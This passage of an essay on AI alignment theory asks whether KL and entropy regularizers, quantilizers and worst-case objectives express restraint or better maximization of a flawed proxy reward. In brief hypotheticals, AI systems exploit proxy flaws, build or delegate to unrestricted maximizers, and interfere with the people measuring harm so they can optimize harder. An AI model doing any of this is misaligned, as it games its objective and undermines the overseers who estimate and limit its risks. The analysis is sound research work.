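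### Entropy bonuses and what the experiments tested

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) gives the corresponding result for entropy. In one of its examples, two actions have rewards 2 and 1. With an entropy bonus of strength 1, the best policy takes the first action 73% of the time and scores 2.31. This worst-case score is higher than either reward because the adversary adds log(1/π(a)) to each reward, which can only increase it.

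Brekelmans and colleagues traced the problem to a constant. If the designer replaces the entropy bonus with a KL anchor to the uniform policy, the policy stays the same and the score drops by log 2, to 1.62. The adversary now lowers the first reward by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62, which is a more sensible way to model an error. I think this makes it a little awkward to infer the designer's fears from the policy, because the same policy has two quite different descriptions of what it guards against.

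In Eysenbach and Levine's experiments on four simulated control tasks, training with an entropy bonus achieved a high worst-case reward and ordinary training did not. However, the worst-case reward was the original reward minus log π(a), and the average of that quantity is the entropy-regularized objective. The result confirms that the training worked, but it provides little evidence about the errors in real reward models.

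Their tests with altered surroundings are more informative. In a simulated pushing task, they added an obstacle that was absent during training. The ordinary policy always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the entropy-trained policy took many routes and often got past it. When they moved the puck partway through an attempt, only the policy with the largest entropy bonus coped with the larger shifts. In both tests, randomness protected against a change in the environment, but the reward was correct throughout.

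Husain and colleagues tested the effect of training on a wrong reward. They trained an agent to swing up a simulated pendulum, but added about 5 to every reward of −5 or lower, which made the worst positions look much better than they were. They measured the agent's performance on the true reward. Some entropy bonus gave better results than none, but too much made performance worse. They found the same pattern with a simulated running robot after adding about 3 to every reward of zero or below. A worst-case correction can therefore help with an error that no adversary chose. But the best strength depended on the task, and the researchers could identify it because they had the true reward.

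### Is planning for the worst a kind of maximization?

Someone could accept all the mathematics and still say that a chooser who looks only at the worst case is showing restraint. Economists have long studied such choosers under the name ambiguity aversion, a dislike of options whose probabilities are unknown. A person might prefer betting on a fair coin to betting on a bent one, whichever side of the bent coin they are offered. Worst-case reasoning explains this preference, but no single probability for the bent coin can, because one of its sides must have at least a 50% chance of landing up.

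Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, worked out which patterns of preference amount to ranking each option f by

min over p of [average of u(f) under p + c(p)]

Here p is a possible set of beliefs about the world, u is the value of an outcome, and c(p) is the penalty the imagined adversary incurs for choosing p. Two older models are special cases. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, the chooser evaluates each option under the worst belief in a fixed set. In Hansen and Sargent's, which macroeconomists use widely, the adversary may pick any belief, but the penalty is proportional to that belief's KL divergence from a benchmark.

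The anchored objective fits Gilboa and Schmeidler's model if one treats the candidate reward functions as the possible states of the world. Hansen and Sargent's model is a worse match, even though it contains a KL divergence, because that divergence measures how much the adversary's beliefs differ from the benchmark, whereas a KL anchor measures how much the chooser's behaviour differs from the reference policy.

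Suppose the benchmark belief about an action's reward is normal with mean μ and variance σ², and the adversary's penalty is θ per nat. Under Hansen and Sargent's rule, the action's value is then μ − σ²/(2θ). The familiar and unfamiliar actions from the previous section had posterior means of 1.6 and 0.5 and variances of 0.2 and 0.9, so with θ = 1 their values are 1.50 and 0.05. The deduction depends on how uncertain the chooser is about each action, not on how often the reference policy takes it.

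Worst-case choice is maximization in a formal sense, because the chooser assigns every policy a number and picks the policy with the highest. But suppose the designers in the three-action example believe that the proxy's errors average out to zero for each action. Always taking the third action then has an expected true reward of 5, compared with 2.44 for the anchored policy. Designers who trust that belief and still choose the anchored policy are exercising restraint, because they give up 2.56 in expected reward by their own best estimate.

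The answer seems to depend on whether the chooser has probabilities worth using. A chooser who can't say how likely different errors are can't calculate an expected value, so the worst-case value is a reasonable candidate for the corrected objective. Designers of reward models are somewhere in between. They can compare the model with fresh human judgements on ordinary replies, but they know very little about its errors on replies that the reference policy almost never produces.

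### Where the adversary's limits come from

A designer who feared certain errors would write them down first and derive the penalty from them. Developers usually choose a KL penalty first, often for convenience or stability, and the set of errors it guards against then follows from the duality.

That set doesn't reflect any evidence about the reward model. The most the adversary can lower an action's reward depends only on β and on how rare the action is, so the worst-case reading doesn't separate reliable scores from unreliable ones. The KL anchor had the same weakness as a stand-in for a Bayesian correction.

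Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, start from the errors instead and derive the penalty from them. If the designer guards against every combination of errors whose squares add up to at most α², the matching penalty is α times the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. This penalty doesn't depend on a reference policy. In the three-action example, a designer with α = 3 would always take the third action, and with α = 4 the best policy is (0, 0.19, 0.81). Neither policy is close to (0.53, 0.14, 0.32).

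If the designer instead puts a separate limit on each action's error, the best policy is no longer random. Suppose the three proxy rewards could be too high by at most 0.1, 0.5 and 4. The worst-case rewards are then 0.9, 1.5 and 1.0, so the designer should take the second action every time. Hedging helps only when cutting one action's reward leaves the adversary less room to cut another's, so an argument for a random policy needs some reason to think the errors are linked in this way.

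Derman and colleagues also give a set of errors that reproduces the KL penalty, different from the one Brekelmans and colleagues found. It allows the adversary to lower each action's reward by up to β log(π(a)/π0(a)), and requires a raise where that figure is negative. These limits change with the policy, but a reward model's errors don't change when a designer considers a different policy, so the set is hard to accept as a description of anyone's uncertainty. The set that Brekelmans and colleagues describe avoids this problem, at least for a single decision. But if two quite different sets produce the same penalty, no one can infer from the penalty which errors the designer had in mind.

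Husain and colleagues' theorem raises a similar doubt because it also covers imitation learning, in which a system copies an expert and has no reward that could be wrong. The theorem still supplies an adversary and a worst-case reward for the imitator.

A defender could reply that the penalty can be made to fit whatever errors the designer fears. In an earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), Eysenbach and Levine proved that for any collection of possible rewards, ordinary entropy-regularized training on some other reward produces the best worst-case policy. But they set that other reward to the logarithm of that policy's probabilities, so a designer has to solve the worst-case problem before the entropy bonus can help with it.

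The strength of the penalty also needs a justification, because the duality holds for any β, and doubling β doubles every cut that the adversary can make. Strzalecki, an economist who gave axioms for Hansen and Sargent's rule, showed how to measure its parameters from a person's observed choices. Developers could in principle measure their own tolerance of reward errors in a similar way, but more commonly they try several values of β and keep the one that works best.

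The same practice prevails in a neighbouring field, which trains systems to withstand disturbed inputs such as noisy sensor readings. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) start from a requirement that performance under the worst disturbance must not fall below a stated level. They attach a multiplier that rises when the system violates the requirement and falls when the system meets it. In this framing, a penalty with a fixed weight is a constraint whose multiplier is never updated. Their KL term compares the policy's behaviour on clean and disturbed inputs and involves no reference policy, so their results don't carry over directly to KL anchors.

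The comparison does suggest a principled way to choose β. An engineer can disturb the inputs, measure the loss in performance and adjust the weight. For a reward model, the equivalent would be to collect fresh human judgements on replies of varying rarity and check whether the model's errors grow roughly in line with log(1/π0), and at what rate. If they did, the worst-case reading would describe a correction for errors the reward model actually makes. Without such a check, the duality shows only that the policy guards against some set of errors, which may not include the real ones.

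## The case for restraint

A designer who averages over possible rewards, or prepares for the worst of them, must first describe how the proxy might be wrong. Supporters of restraint doubt that anyone can describe this well enough to make full-strength maximization safe. Their case depends on what counts as restraint, which philosophers have debated since the 1980s under the name satisficing, a term from economics for choosing an option that is good enough.

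### Turning down something better

Someone selling a house might take the first satisfactory offer because waiting for a higher one takes time and carries risk. That seller is still maximizing, because they care about time and risk as well as price. Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, wanted examples in which no hidden trade-off explains the choice. In one, an office worker who is neither hungry nor full knows they would enjoy one of the free snacks beside their desk but doesn't take one. Perhaps the worker doesn't regard a snack as a good thing at that moment, so Slote added an example with higher stakes. A fairy-tale hero gets one wish and asks for enough money to live comfortably. He admits that more would make him better off, but he repeats the request when the wish-granter asks whether he is sure.

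The hero might fear offending the wish-granter or being corrupted by great wealth. In response to the philosopher Philip Pettit, Slote conceded that a hero with such a motive is still seeking what is best for himself, but denied that such a motive must always be present.

Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, defended satisficing as a rule for ending a search. An optimizer who accounts for the time and effort of searching stops when the chance of finding something better, multiplied by its value, no longer justifies looking further. A satisficer stops after finding something good enough and doesn't need to estimate these quantities. Satisficing can make a person's life better overall, because searching for the best toothpaste, or even for the best moment to stop searching, takes time away from other goals.

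But Schmidtz thought it irrational to turn down a clearly better option that is already available. Suppose the seller receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same time and prefers the larger. Both are satisfactory, so that can't be a reason to take the smaller. Michael Byron's *Satisficing and optimality* (1998) starts from the common view that practical reason only finds suitable means to our ends, and on that view it is hard to see why anyone should choose the worse of two means. According to Metapsychology's *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a review of a later collection of essays, Byron, James Dreier, Schmidtz and Jan Narveson denied that satisficing is rational for its own sake.

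Schmidtz discussed one case in which the chooser has to pass up something better. An immortal person owns a wine that improves every day, so waiting another day would always be better. Picking New Year's Eve is still rational, because the alternative is never to drink the wine. An AI system built to make one pink car would be in the same position if it could always use more energy to make success slightly more certain. No plan would be best, so the system would need a reason to stop that doesn't come from its score.

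This debate implies that AI developers who stop short of the policy they judge best show restraint only if adopting that policy would require no extra resources or effort. A developer who ends training early to save computing time is not showing restraint in Slote's sense, because cheaper computing would remove the reason for stopping.

Slote's hero is not a close model for a restrained AI developer, though, because he knows that more money would be better and is content without it. AI developers have no reason to be content with less true reward if they could reliably get more, but they doubt whether their best estimate should guide them. Schmidtz allows for that doubt, since he condemns only rejecting an option that the chooser recognizes as clearly better. His paper opens with a person who is torn between fighting for a cause and staying with a family, and who sees no reason to trust the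 expected utility formula when every number in it is a guess.

### Quantilizers and their guarantee

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer builds this distrust into a system. It ranks actions by proxy reward and keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the reference policy's probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to its reference probability. With q = 1, the quantilizer copies the reference policy. As q shrinks, it approaches pure maximization of the proxy over the actions the reference policy might take.

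In the three-action example, the reference probabilities are (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and the proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 5. The second and third actions make up the top tenth. Multiplying their probabilities by ten gives the policy (0, 0.9, 0.1), which has an average proxy reward of 2.3.

The guarantee takes two lines to prove. Call the quantilizer's policy Q. An action wholly inside the top fraction has 1/q times its old probability. An action on the boundary gets less than that, and an action below it gets zero. So for every action

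Q(a) ≤ π0(a) / q

Now let c(a) be some harm that the proxy misses, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over actions gives

average of c under Q ≤ (average of c under π0) / q

According to *New paper*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, a 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times as much harm on average as its reference policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. If the third action does 100 units of harm and the others do none, the reference policy averages 1 unit and the 0.1-quantilizer averages 10, which is exactly the limit. The designer doesn't have to know which action is harmful, as long as the reference policy does little harm on average.

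Taylor also proved that the quantilizer earns the most proxy reward of any policy that guarantees the same limit on average harm. Suppose the designer knows only that the hidden harm averages k under the reference policy. For any other policy, let t be the largest factor by which it raises an action's probability. All the harm might come from that one action, in which case the policy's average harm is tk. To guarantee average harm of at most k/q, the designer therefore can't let any action become more than 1/q times as likely. Within that limit, the policy with the most proxy reward is the quantilizer, which gives the highest-scoring actions their full allowance until the probabilities add up to one.

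### When quantilizing works

The proof of optimality assumes that the proxy can omit harms but not benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, allows for both, modeling the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden part that averages at least −k under the reference policy. In this model, the policy with the best guarantee depends on how large the hidden gains and losses can be.

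| Hidden gains | Hidden losses | Policy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Unlimited | Quantilizer |
| Unlimited | Limited | Pure maximizer or reference policy |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Reference policy |

The last row holds because any policy other than the reference takes some actions more often than the reference does and others less often. A hidden loss on an action it takes more often, balanced by a hidden gain on one it takes less often, can lower that policy's average without limit while leaving the reference policy's average unchanged. The guarantee is therefore most useful for tasks where the possible surprises are mostly bad.

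Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy measured how far right the car was, and a pure maximizer kept it on the right-hand hill. In another, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the maximizer made it lean until it fell over. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick Carey assumed the designer did not want. To approximate a quantilizer, Carey trained neural networks to imitate only the highest-scoring fraction of human demonstrations.

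The quantilizers beat the pure maximizer on all three tasks, but they compared less favourably with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, which is also a kind of restraint. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including Pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied. The experiments are good evidence for staying close to human behaviour but rather weak evidence for selecting the highest-scoring part of it. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, an advocate of risk-averse AI still described training a quantilizer as an open problem.

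q can be too high or too low. Suppose that out of every 1,000 actions from the reference policy, 900 are mediocre, 99 are good, and the remaining one, which has the highest proxy reward, exploits a flaw in the proxy. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer takes a good action 99% of the time. With q = 0.5 it takes a mediocre one 80% of the time, and with q = 0.001 it always exploits the flaw. If every high-scoring action exploited a flaw, no q would help, and the designer would need a better proxy.

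### Doubts that a probability distribution leaves out

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional form of Goodhart's law. He was responding to Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, who had argued that designers can beat Goodhart's law by representing all of their uncertainty about the right objective and accounting for it. In the simplest version, the AI gives each candidate objective a probability and maximizes their probability-weighted average.

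Demski's initial intuition was that if somewhat wrong objectives are dangerous to maximize, a weighted average of them should be dangerous too, because it is also somewhat wrong. The average may be more accurate than any single candidate, and so can be optimized harder before it becomes dangerous, but he saw this as a difference of degree.

The average can also fail to protect the true objective, even when that objective has substantial weight. Suppose every candidate rates outcomes from 0 to 1, and the true objective has a weight of 0.4. An outcome worth 1 on all the other candidates and 0 on the true one scores 0.6, while an outcome with the opposite ratings scores 0.4. Only a weight above one half guarantees that the maximizer won't sacrifice the true objective entirely.

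Armstrong replied that this worst case arises only when value is roughly proportional to resources. For example, an optimizer might divide a budget between the true objective, with weight 0.4, and a single rival, with weight 0.6. If each objective's value equals its share of the budget, the optimizer gives everything to the rival. If the value is instead the square root of the share, so that losing the last few resources reduces value the most, the true objective gets 31% of the budget and reaches 55% of its maximum value.

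David Manheim defended mixtures for another case, where the designers have mistaken a symptom of their goal for its cause. Suppose an AI gives half its weight to endorphins in the brain and half to a measure of what people regard as happiness. Happy people have endorphins too, so plans that make people happy tend to do well on both measures. Demski replied with the example of an AI that can't tell whether its goal is paperclips or staples. It could make an object that works as both, but if each one takes more than twice the material of a plain paperclip or staple, and the odds are even, the AI does better by pursuing only one of the goals. A mixture therefore protects the true objective only if the candidates overlap enough, which designers have to know or assume.

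Demski's more technical objection is that Bayesian guarantees usually assume realizability, meaning that at least one hypothesis under consideration is true. For example, a learner might believe that a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, when it is actually fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two thirds and each tail halves them. The odds drift at random, and the learner becomes nearly certain of one false hypothesis, then of the other, without ever settling. An AI system faces a similar problem, because it is a small part of the world and can't represent all of it.

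Armstrong accepted that his approach needs realizability, meaning that the set of candidate objectives must contain the right one. In his research, designers define the right objective as the output of a specified procedure, so a large enough set contains it by construction. Demski doubted that people have anything as exact as a utility function for the procedure to find.

A learner is calibrated if nobody could improve its estimates by systematically shifting them up or down according to their size. A Bayesian with a poor prior can keep overestimating in the same way even while updating on the evidence. A calibrated learner can't do this for long, because it uses its record of errors to correct itself. Demski thought calibration dealt with the regressional form of Goodhart's law better than Bayesian updating does. But building this record takes many cases, and few exist for the actions that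 look best.

Demski agreed that designers should quantify their uncertainty as best they can and then maximize, provided that the resulting distribution captures their beliefs exactly. But the distribution inside a real system is a simplified stand-in that they hope is good enough, so it leaves out some of what they worry about. Advocates of restraint therefore want a limit on optimization as well as a corrected objective. Yudkowsky gave similar advice from computer security, which is to make each part of a system as safe as possible and then assume that it contains a flaw anyway.

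### Capping optimization by reliability

Demski liked that a quantilizer can safely use more optimization when its designers are surer of the objective. Jeremy Gillen proposes setting the amount of optimization by measurement in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*. The designers fit a probability distribution over utility functions to people's judgements, then test it on judgements they held back. The test gives them a generalization bound, an upper limit on the distribution's average error over familiar behaviour.

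Gillen shifts the error measure so that it is never negative, which lets him reuse Taylor's proof. A policy that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in familiar behaviour can multiply the average error by at most 1/q. An error limit of 0.02 on familiar behaviour therefore becomes 0.2 at q = 0.1 and 2 at q = 0.01. The designers choose the policy with the best worst case across all the true utility functions compatible with the larger limit. A more reliable proxy has a lower initial limit, which allows a smaller q. In Gillen's toy examples, the best policy was often a quantilizer. Sometimes it also left out the highest-scoring actions because their estimates were too noisy.

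In practice, theoretical bounds can be very loose. Gillen cites a bound of about 16% on the error rate of a system that reads handwritten digits, when the estimated rate is 1.8%. A loose bound forces the designer to give up more performance than the real errors justify. Gillen expects the method to strongly limit capabilities until designers get much better at teaching systems what people value, and he admits that developers will be tempted to bypass it. The bound is also an average over familiar behaviour, so it gives little useful information about situations that never arise in that behaviour.

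Even so, the proposal comes close to what the restraint view needs. The designers measure the proxy's reliability where they can and limit how far the system moves from those conditions, so they don't have to describe the proxy's errors in unfamiliar ones.

### The designer's choice and the system's behaviour

The last step of Gillen's method is a maximization, which suggests a reply to the restraint view. Designers who cap optimization because of doubts they can't write down are still doing what seems best to them, given those doubts. Yudkowsky himself described quantilizing as maximizing expected utility against an adversary that can make some outcomes arbitrarily bad but can't make the status quo more than moderately bad on average. The duality theorems give a similar adversary for KL anchors and many other regularizers.

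The three-action example shows the extent of the reduction. Let k again be the average hidden harm under the reference policy, and let an adversary choose which actions cause it. A quantilizer's guaranteed true reward is then its average proxy reward minus k/q, and the best q depends only on k.

| Average hidden harm k | Best q | Policy | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | 0.01 | Always the third action | 5 − 100k |
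| 0.03 to 0.13 | 0.1 | (0, 0.9, 0.1) | 2.3 − 10k |
| Above 0.13 | 1 | Reference policy | 1.13 − k |

A designer who estimates k at 0.05 and has no idea where the harm lies would choose q = 0.1, which guarantees 1.8, compared with 1.08 for the reference policy and 0 for always taking the third action. Someone who wanted the highest guarantee would choose this quantilizer even if they didn't value restraint. Choosing it gives up expected value for restraint only if the designer has a definite view of where the harm lies. For example, if the designer believed every action did the same 0.05 of harm, always taking the third action would average 4.95 and the quantilizer only 2.25.

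So the reply rebuts many claims that the designer is showing restraint. It doesn't remove the category of mild optimization, because that category describes the system, not the designer. If a delivery company fits speed limiters to its vans because it expects this to maximize profit, the vans still can't exceed the limit.

A system that maximizes at full strength can also be cautious. Suppose an AI values money at the square root of the amount. It prefers a certain 40 to an even chance of 100 or nothing, because the expected utilities are about 6.3 and 5. The advocate of risk-averse AI at Forethought pointed out that such caution is compatible with expected utility maximization and contrasted it with quantilizing. But this AI still searches for the best cautious plan, and may find one that looks best because of a flaw in its utility function. Yudkowsky made a similar point about systems told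 to have little impact on the world, which might try as hard as they could to push their measured impact towards zero, with strange results. A mild optimizer is less likely to exploit flaws in any objective, including a cautious one.

It may also matter whether the designer or the system does the worst-case calculation. A system that chose its own q to maximize the guarantee would benefit from a lower estimate of k, which would let it optimize more. It could therefore have a reason to gather evidence about the harm, and perhaps to interfere with the people measuring it. If q is fixed, changing the estimate doesn't let the system optimize more. Gillen's distribution over utility functions also stays fixed throughout deployment, so the system can't become increasingly certain that it has found the right one.

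### Staying mild

Yudkowsky wanted the degree of mildness to be adjustable, and in a quantilizer q adjusts it. Gillen relates q to a definition of optimization power as the number of times a search halves the set of options. By that definition, a 0.1-quantilizer makes about 3.3 halvings and a 0.001-quantilizer about 10. This partly answers Taylor et al.'s complaint that nobody could measure how hard a system optimizes, although the measurement is always relative to a reference policy.

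His other main condition was that a mild system should not replace itself with a maximizer or build one. Ordinary satisficing doesn't meet this condition. Suppose a system may adopt any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of producing a pink car. It may then adopt a plan with a 0.99999999 chance, however extreme, or build a powerful maximizer to do the job. The rule allows the system to remain a satisficer but doesn't require it to. Limiting effort doesn't solve the problem, because building a maximizer might be the easiest way to get the car painted. Yudkowsky concluded that any optimizers the system creates should count towards how hard it is optimizing, and he regarded this as the key unsolved part of mild optimization.

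A quantilizer does better because the reference policy may be unlikely to delegate to a maximizer, even though delegating is a good way to pass a threshold. If the reference policy would delegate once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in ten thousand. A KL anchor sets no such fixed limit, because a high enough proxy reward can outweigh its penalty.

The protection is only as good as the reference policy. If the reference policy delegates 5% of its tasks to another powerful optimizer, and those plans score highest, a 0.05-quantilizer will delegate every time. Gillen accepts that quantilizers are not always stable in this respect, and his best guess at a remedy is to also penalize policies that gain much more power than the designers would expect from a quantilizer.

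## Two other views: a training aid, or a difference without content

Defenders of better maximization and defenders of restraint agree that regularizers are useful because the proxy reward may be wrong. Researchers who train systems often give a more mundane reason, that training goes badly without them. If that is the main reason, an entropy bonus or a KL anchor would be worth having even with a perfect reward.

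### Randomness that makes learning easier

Reinforcement learning can reward only the actions that the system tries. A policy that settles early on one decent action stops trying the others, and may never find a better one. The usual explanation of entropy bonuses is that they encourage exploration by delaying this settling.

Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, found that an entropy bonus can help for reasons other than exploration. They put an agent in a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a better one in another. They gave the training procedure the exact direction of improvement at every step, so training didn't depend on which squares the agent happened to visit. About 25% of the random starting points still led to the lesser reward. When they added an entropy bonus and gradually reduced it during training,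 none did.

The running example, whose three actions have proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 5, shows one source of the difficulty. Suppose a policy has an adjustable score for each action, and each training step changes the score of action a in proportion to π(a) × (r(a) − average reward). If the policy almost always takes the first action and takes the third once in 10,000 times, the third action's score rises at a rate of 0.0004, even though its reward is 5 and the average is about 1. An entropy bonus of strength 1 adds log(1/π(a)) to each action's reward, so rarer actions get a larger bonus. The third action's bonus is about 9.2, which raises the rate to 0.0013.

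In the grid, Ahmed and colleagues found that the objective was nearly flat around the worse solution, and that policies between it and the better solution performed poorly. With the entropy bonus, many directions away from the worse solution became improvements. Making the policies more random also created a smooth path between the two solutions.

They then trained simulated robots, this time setting the amount of randomness directly. For a hopping robot and a walking one, the most random policies could be trained with steps ten times larger than the least random ones could. The more random policies also ended with 2 to 8 times the reward. A running robot reached a similar final reward at every setting. The researchers averaged only five runs per setting and were cautious about fine comparisons, but the contrast between robots suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the task.

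They measured all of these rewards with the randomness switched off, so it did not restrain the finished policy. Nor was it a correction, because the reward was correct throughout. This complicates the interpretation of the experiments by Husain and colleagues, in which an entropy bonus helped agents trained on a corrupted reward. Some of that help may have come from easier training, and that part would have appeared with the correct reward too.

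### A price on information, or a prior over replies

In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) derived the KL penalty from the cost of making a decision. Deliberation takes time, and an antelope that considered every escape route before running would be caught. Ortega and Braun assumed that the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities depends only on the probability of the narrower set, that less probable sets cost more, and that the costs of successive steps add up. Only a logarithm meets these conditions, so narrowing to a set of probability p costs β log(1/p). Narrowing to a set of probability 1/100 costs 4.61β, whether in one step or in two steps of 1/10 at 2.30β each. For a whole policy, the cost is β × KL(π‖π0).

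This creates a paradox, because a chooser who weighed the effort of thinking would face a harder problem than one who just looked for the best option. Ortega and Braun answer with a chooser that draws options at random from the reference policy, remembers the best so far, and stops when its resources run out, without ever reasoning about the effort. In one of their examples, the options are worth between 1 and 10, each draw subtracts 0.02 from the final value, and it is best to stop after about 35 draws.

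Taking the best of several draws matches a KL anchor only approximately. In the running example, with reference probabilities of (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), the best of 39 draws is the third action about 32% of the time, and the anchored policy with β = 1 takes that action equally often. But the full policy is (0.02, 0.66, 0.32) for the best of 39 draws and (0.53, 0.14, 0.32) with the anchor. Ortega and Braun prove that the gap between the two kinds of policy vanishes as the number of draws grows, though this is largely because both end up always taking the best action.

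A language model uses about the same computation to write a hundred words whether or not the reference policy would have written them. Interpreting regularization as a limit on computation therefore fits the search for good replies during training better than it fits the finished model. Proponents of this interpretation did not treat it as the only one. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) presents the same objective both as a limit on search and as a way to represent uncertainty about the chooser's model of the world.

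*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats a language model's reference policy as a prior over replies and exp(r/β) as evidence. Bayes' rule then gives exactly the anchored policy πᵦ, which training approximates. This prior differs from the one in the earlier Bayesian correction, which concerned beliefs about the true reward. Korbak and colleagues argue that a pure maximizer would always produce its highest-scoring text, and that nobody would want this even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They concede that a user who asks for a translation may want only the best one, but keeping a full distribution can also show how uncertain the model is.

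If a designer wants varied output, no score for single replies can express that goal. The KL term then becomes part of the goal. This reading is close to the better-maximization view, but it applies even if the scores of individual replies contain no error.

### Choosing among correct answers

A penalty serves a different purpose when the reward is checked, such as 1 for a correct mathematical answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every policy that always answers correctly earns the maximum reward, whether it repeats one memorized solution or varies its solutions. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the KL term selects among these policies. As β approaches zero, πᵦ approaches the reference policy with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up in proportion.

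In one of his examples, the reference policy gives five answers with probabilities (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25), and the first three are correct. Removing the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0), which is 0.69 nats from the reference. A policy that always gives the first answer is just as accurate but 2.30 nats away. With β = 0.01, the first policy scores 0.993 on the penalized objective and the second 0.977. The penalty here chooses between equally accurate policies, so its restraint sacrifices no reward, and the reward contains no error for it to correct.

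Because the reward has only two values, Dymetman can also calculate which β gives a chosen accuracy. For 90% correct answers, β should be about 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. The same β can therefore lead to quite different accuracies for different models.

The tie-break works only if the model can represent the policy that the penalty favours. Dymetman tested this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence counts as correct if its first and last symbols match. The model generated each symbol from only the one before it, so it had no access to the first symbol when generating the last. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. Other policies that the model could represent were much closer to the ideal one, but they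 were less accurate, and when β is small, accuracy outweighs everything else.

A model without this limitation also collapsed when Dymetman trained it from the reference policy with a small β. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. So even when the reward is exactly right, a very weak penalty can be a poor training aid.

### One policy under two descriptions

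A sceptic can object that all these views describe the same mathematics in different words. Ortega and Lee concede the general point in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that any policy optimizes some objective. For example, scoring every policy π by −KL(π‖p) makes the policy p the unique optimum. Both a quantilizer and a system that chooses its actions at random maximize an objective of this kind.

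For a KL anchor there is a much less contrived redescription, known as the Gumbel-max trick. Give each action its own random number U(a), drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and turn it into noise G(a) = −log(−log U(a)). Then take the action with the largest value of

r(a)/β + log π0(a) + G(a)

This rule always takes the top-scoring action, yet over many draws it takes each action exactly as often as πᵦ does.

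To see why, write w(a) = π0(a) × exp(r(a)/β), so that the first two terms of the score add up to log w(a). The quantity −log U(a) behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that is equally likely to ring at any moment, however long it has been silent. The whole score equals −log of (waiting time / w(a)). If alarm a runs at speed w(a), it rings at time (waiting time / w(a)), so the action with the highest score is the one whose alarm rings first. At every moment, each alarm's chance of ringing next is proportional to its speed, so alarm a rings first with probability w(a) divided by the sum of all the speeds, which is the formula for πᵦ(a).

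With β = 1, the three actions in the running example have scores of 0.89, −0.41 and 0.39 before the noise. If the noise is 0.4, 1.2 and −0.3, the totals are 1.29, 0.79 and 0.09, and the first action wins. If the noise is −0.3, 0.5 and 1.1, the third action wins with 1.49. Over many draws, the actions win 53%, 14% and 32% of the time.

*Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) traces the identity to Gumbel (1954) and Maddison et al. (2014). *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) lists dialogue and translation systems among the identity's uses. The average winning score, multiplied by β, is β log Z + 0.577β, which is the anchored policy's score on J plus a constant. Ortega and Braun mention a similar result in economics, where McFadden showed that people who always choose what they value most can appear to choose at random if their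 valuations include this kind of noise. So the anchored policy can be described as a softened choice or as hard maximization of noisy scores, and no sample of its actions will show which description is right.

Watching the system in more situations wouldn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's goals from its way of pursuing them, even if an observer sees its policy in many environments. A system that always takes the third action might be maximizing r, or it might have −r as its goal and always choose the worst action by that standard. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about values that observation can't supply.

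### What redescription leaves open

Two drivers are going 30 in thick fog. One has judged 30 to be the best speed given how far she can see, and the other has promised never to exceed it. Someone watching the road couldn't tell them apart until the fog lifted and only the first sped up.

Something similar applies to regularizers. The softened choice and the noisy maximization give the same policy for every r, π0 and β. But the views differ on why β has the value it has and what should happen to it when the proxy improves. The tailor-made objective −KL(π‖p) doesn't help with either question. It fits today's policy perfectly, but if the designers change the reward and retrain, someone has to write a new objective.

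Designers are also better placed than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer. They chose the proxy, the reference policy and β, so they know all three and can change one while holding the others fixed. They usually don't have the true reward, so some of the tests below are practical only in laboratory settings where researchers have a trusted stand-in for it.

| Test | Better maximization | Restraint | Training aid |
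|---|---|---|---|
| Does the best penalty shrink to zero as the proxy becomes accurate? | Yes | Only if designers can confirm the accuracy on unfamiliar actions | Not necessarily, since a correct reward can still be hard to learn from |
| Can an explicit estimate of reward error replace it without loss? | Yes, if the estimate is good | No, because the estimate omits errors nobody foresaw | No, because training would still suffer |
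| Is it set stronger than true performance warrants? | No | Yes | Not on purpose |
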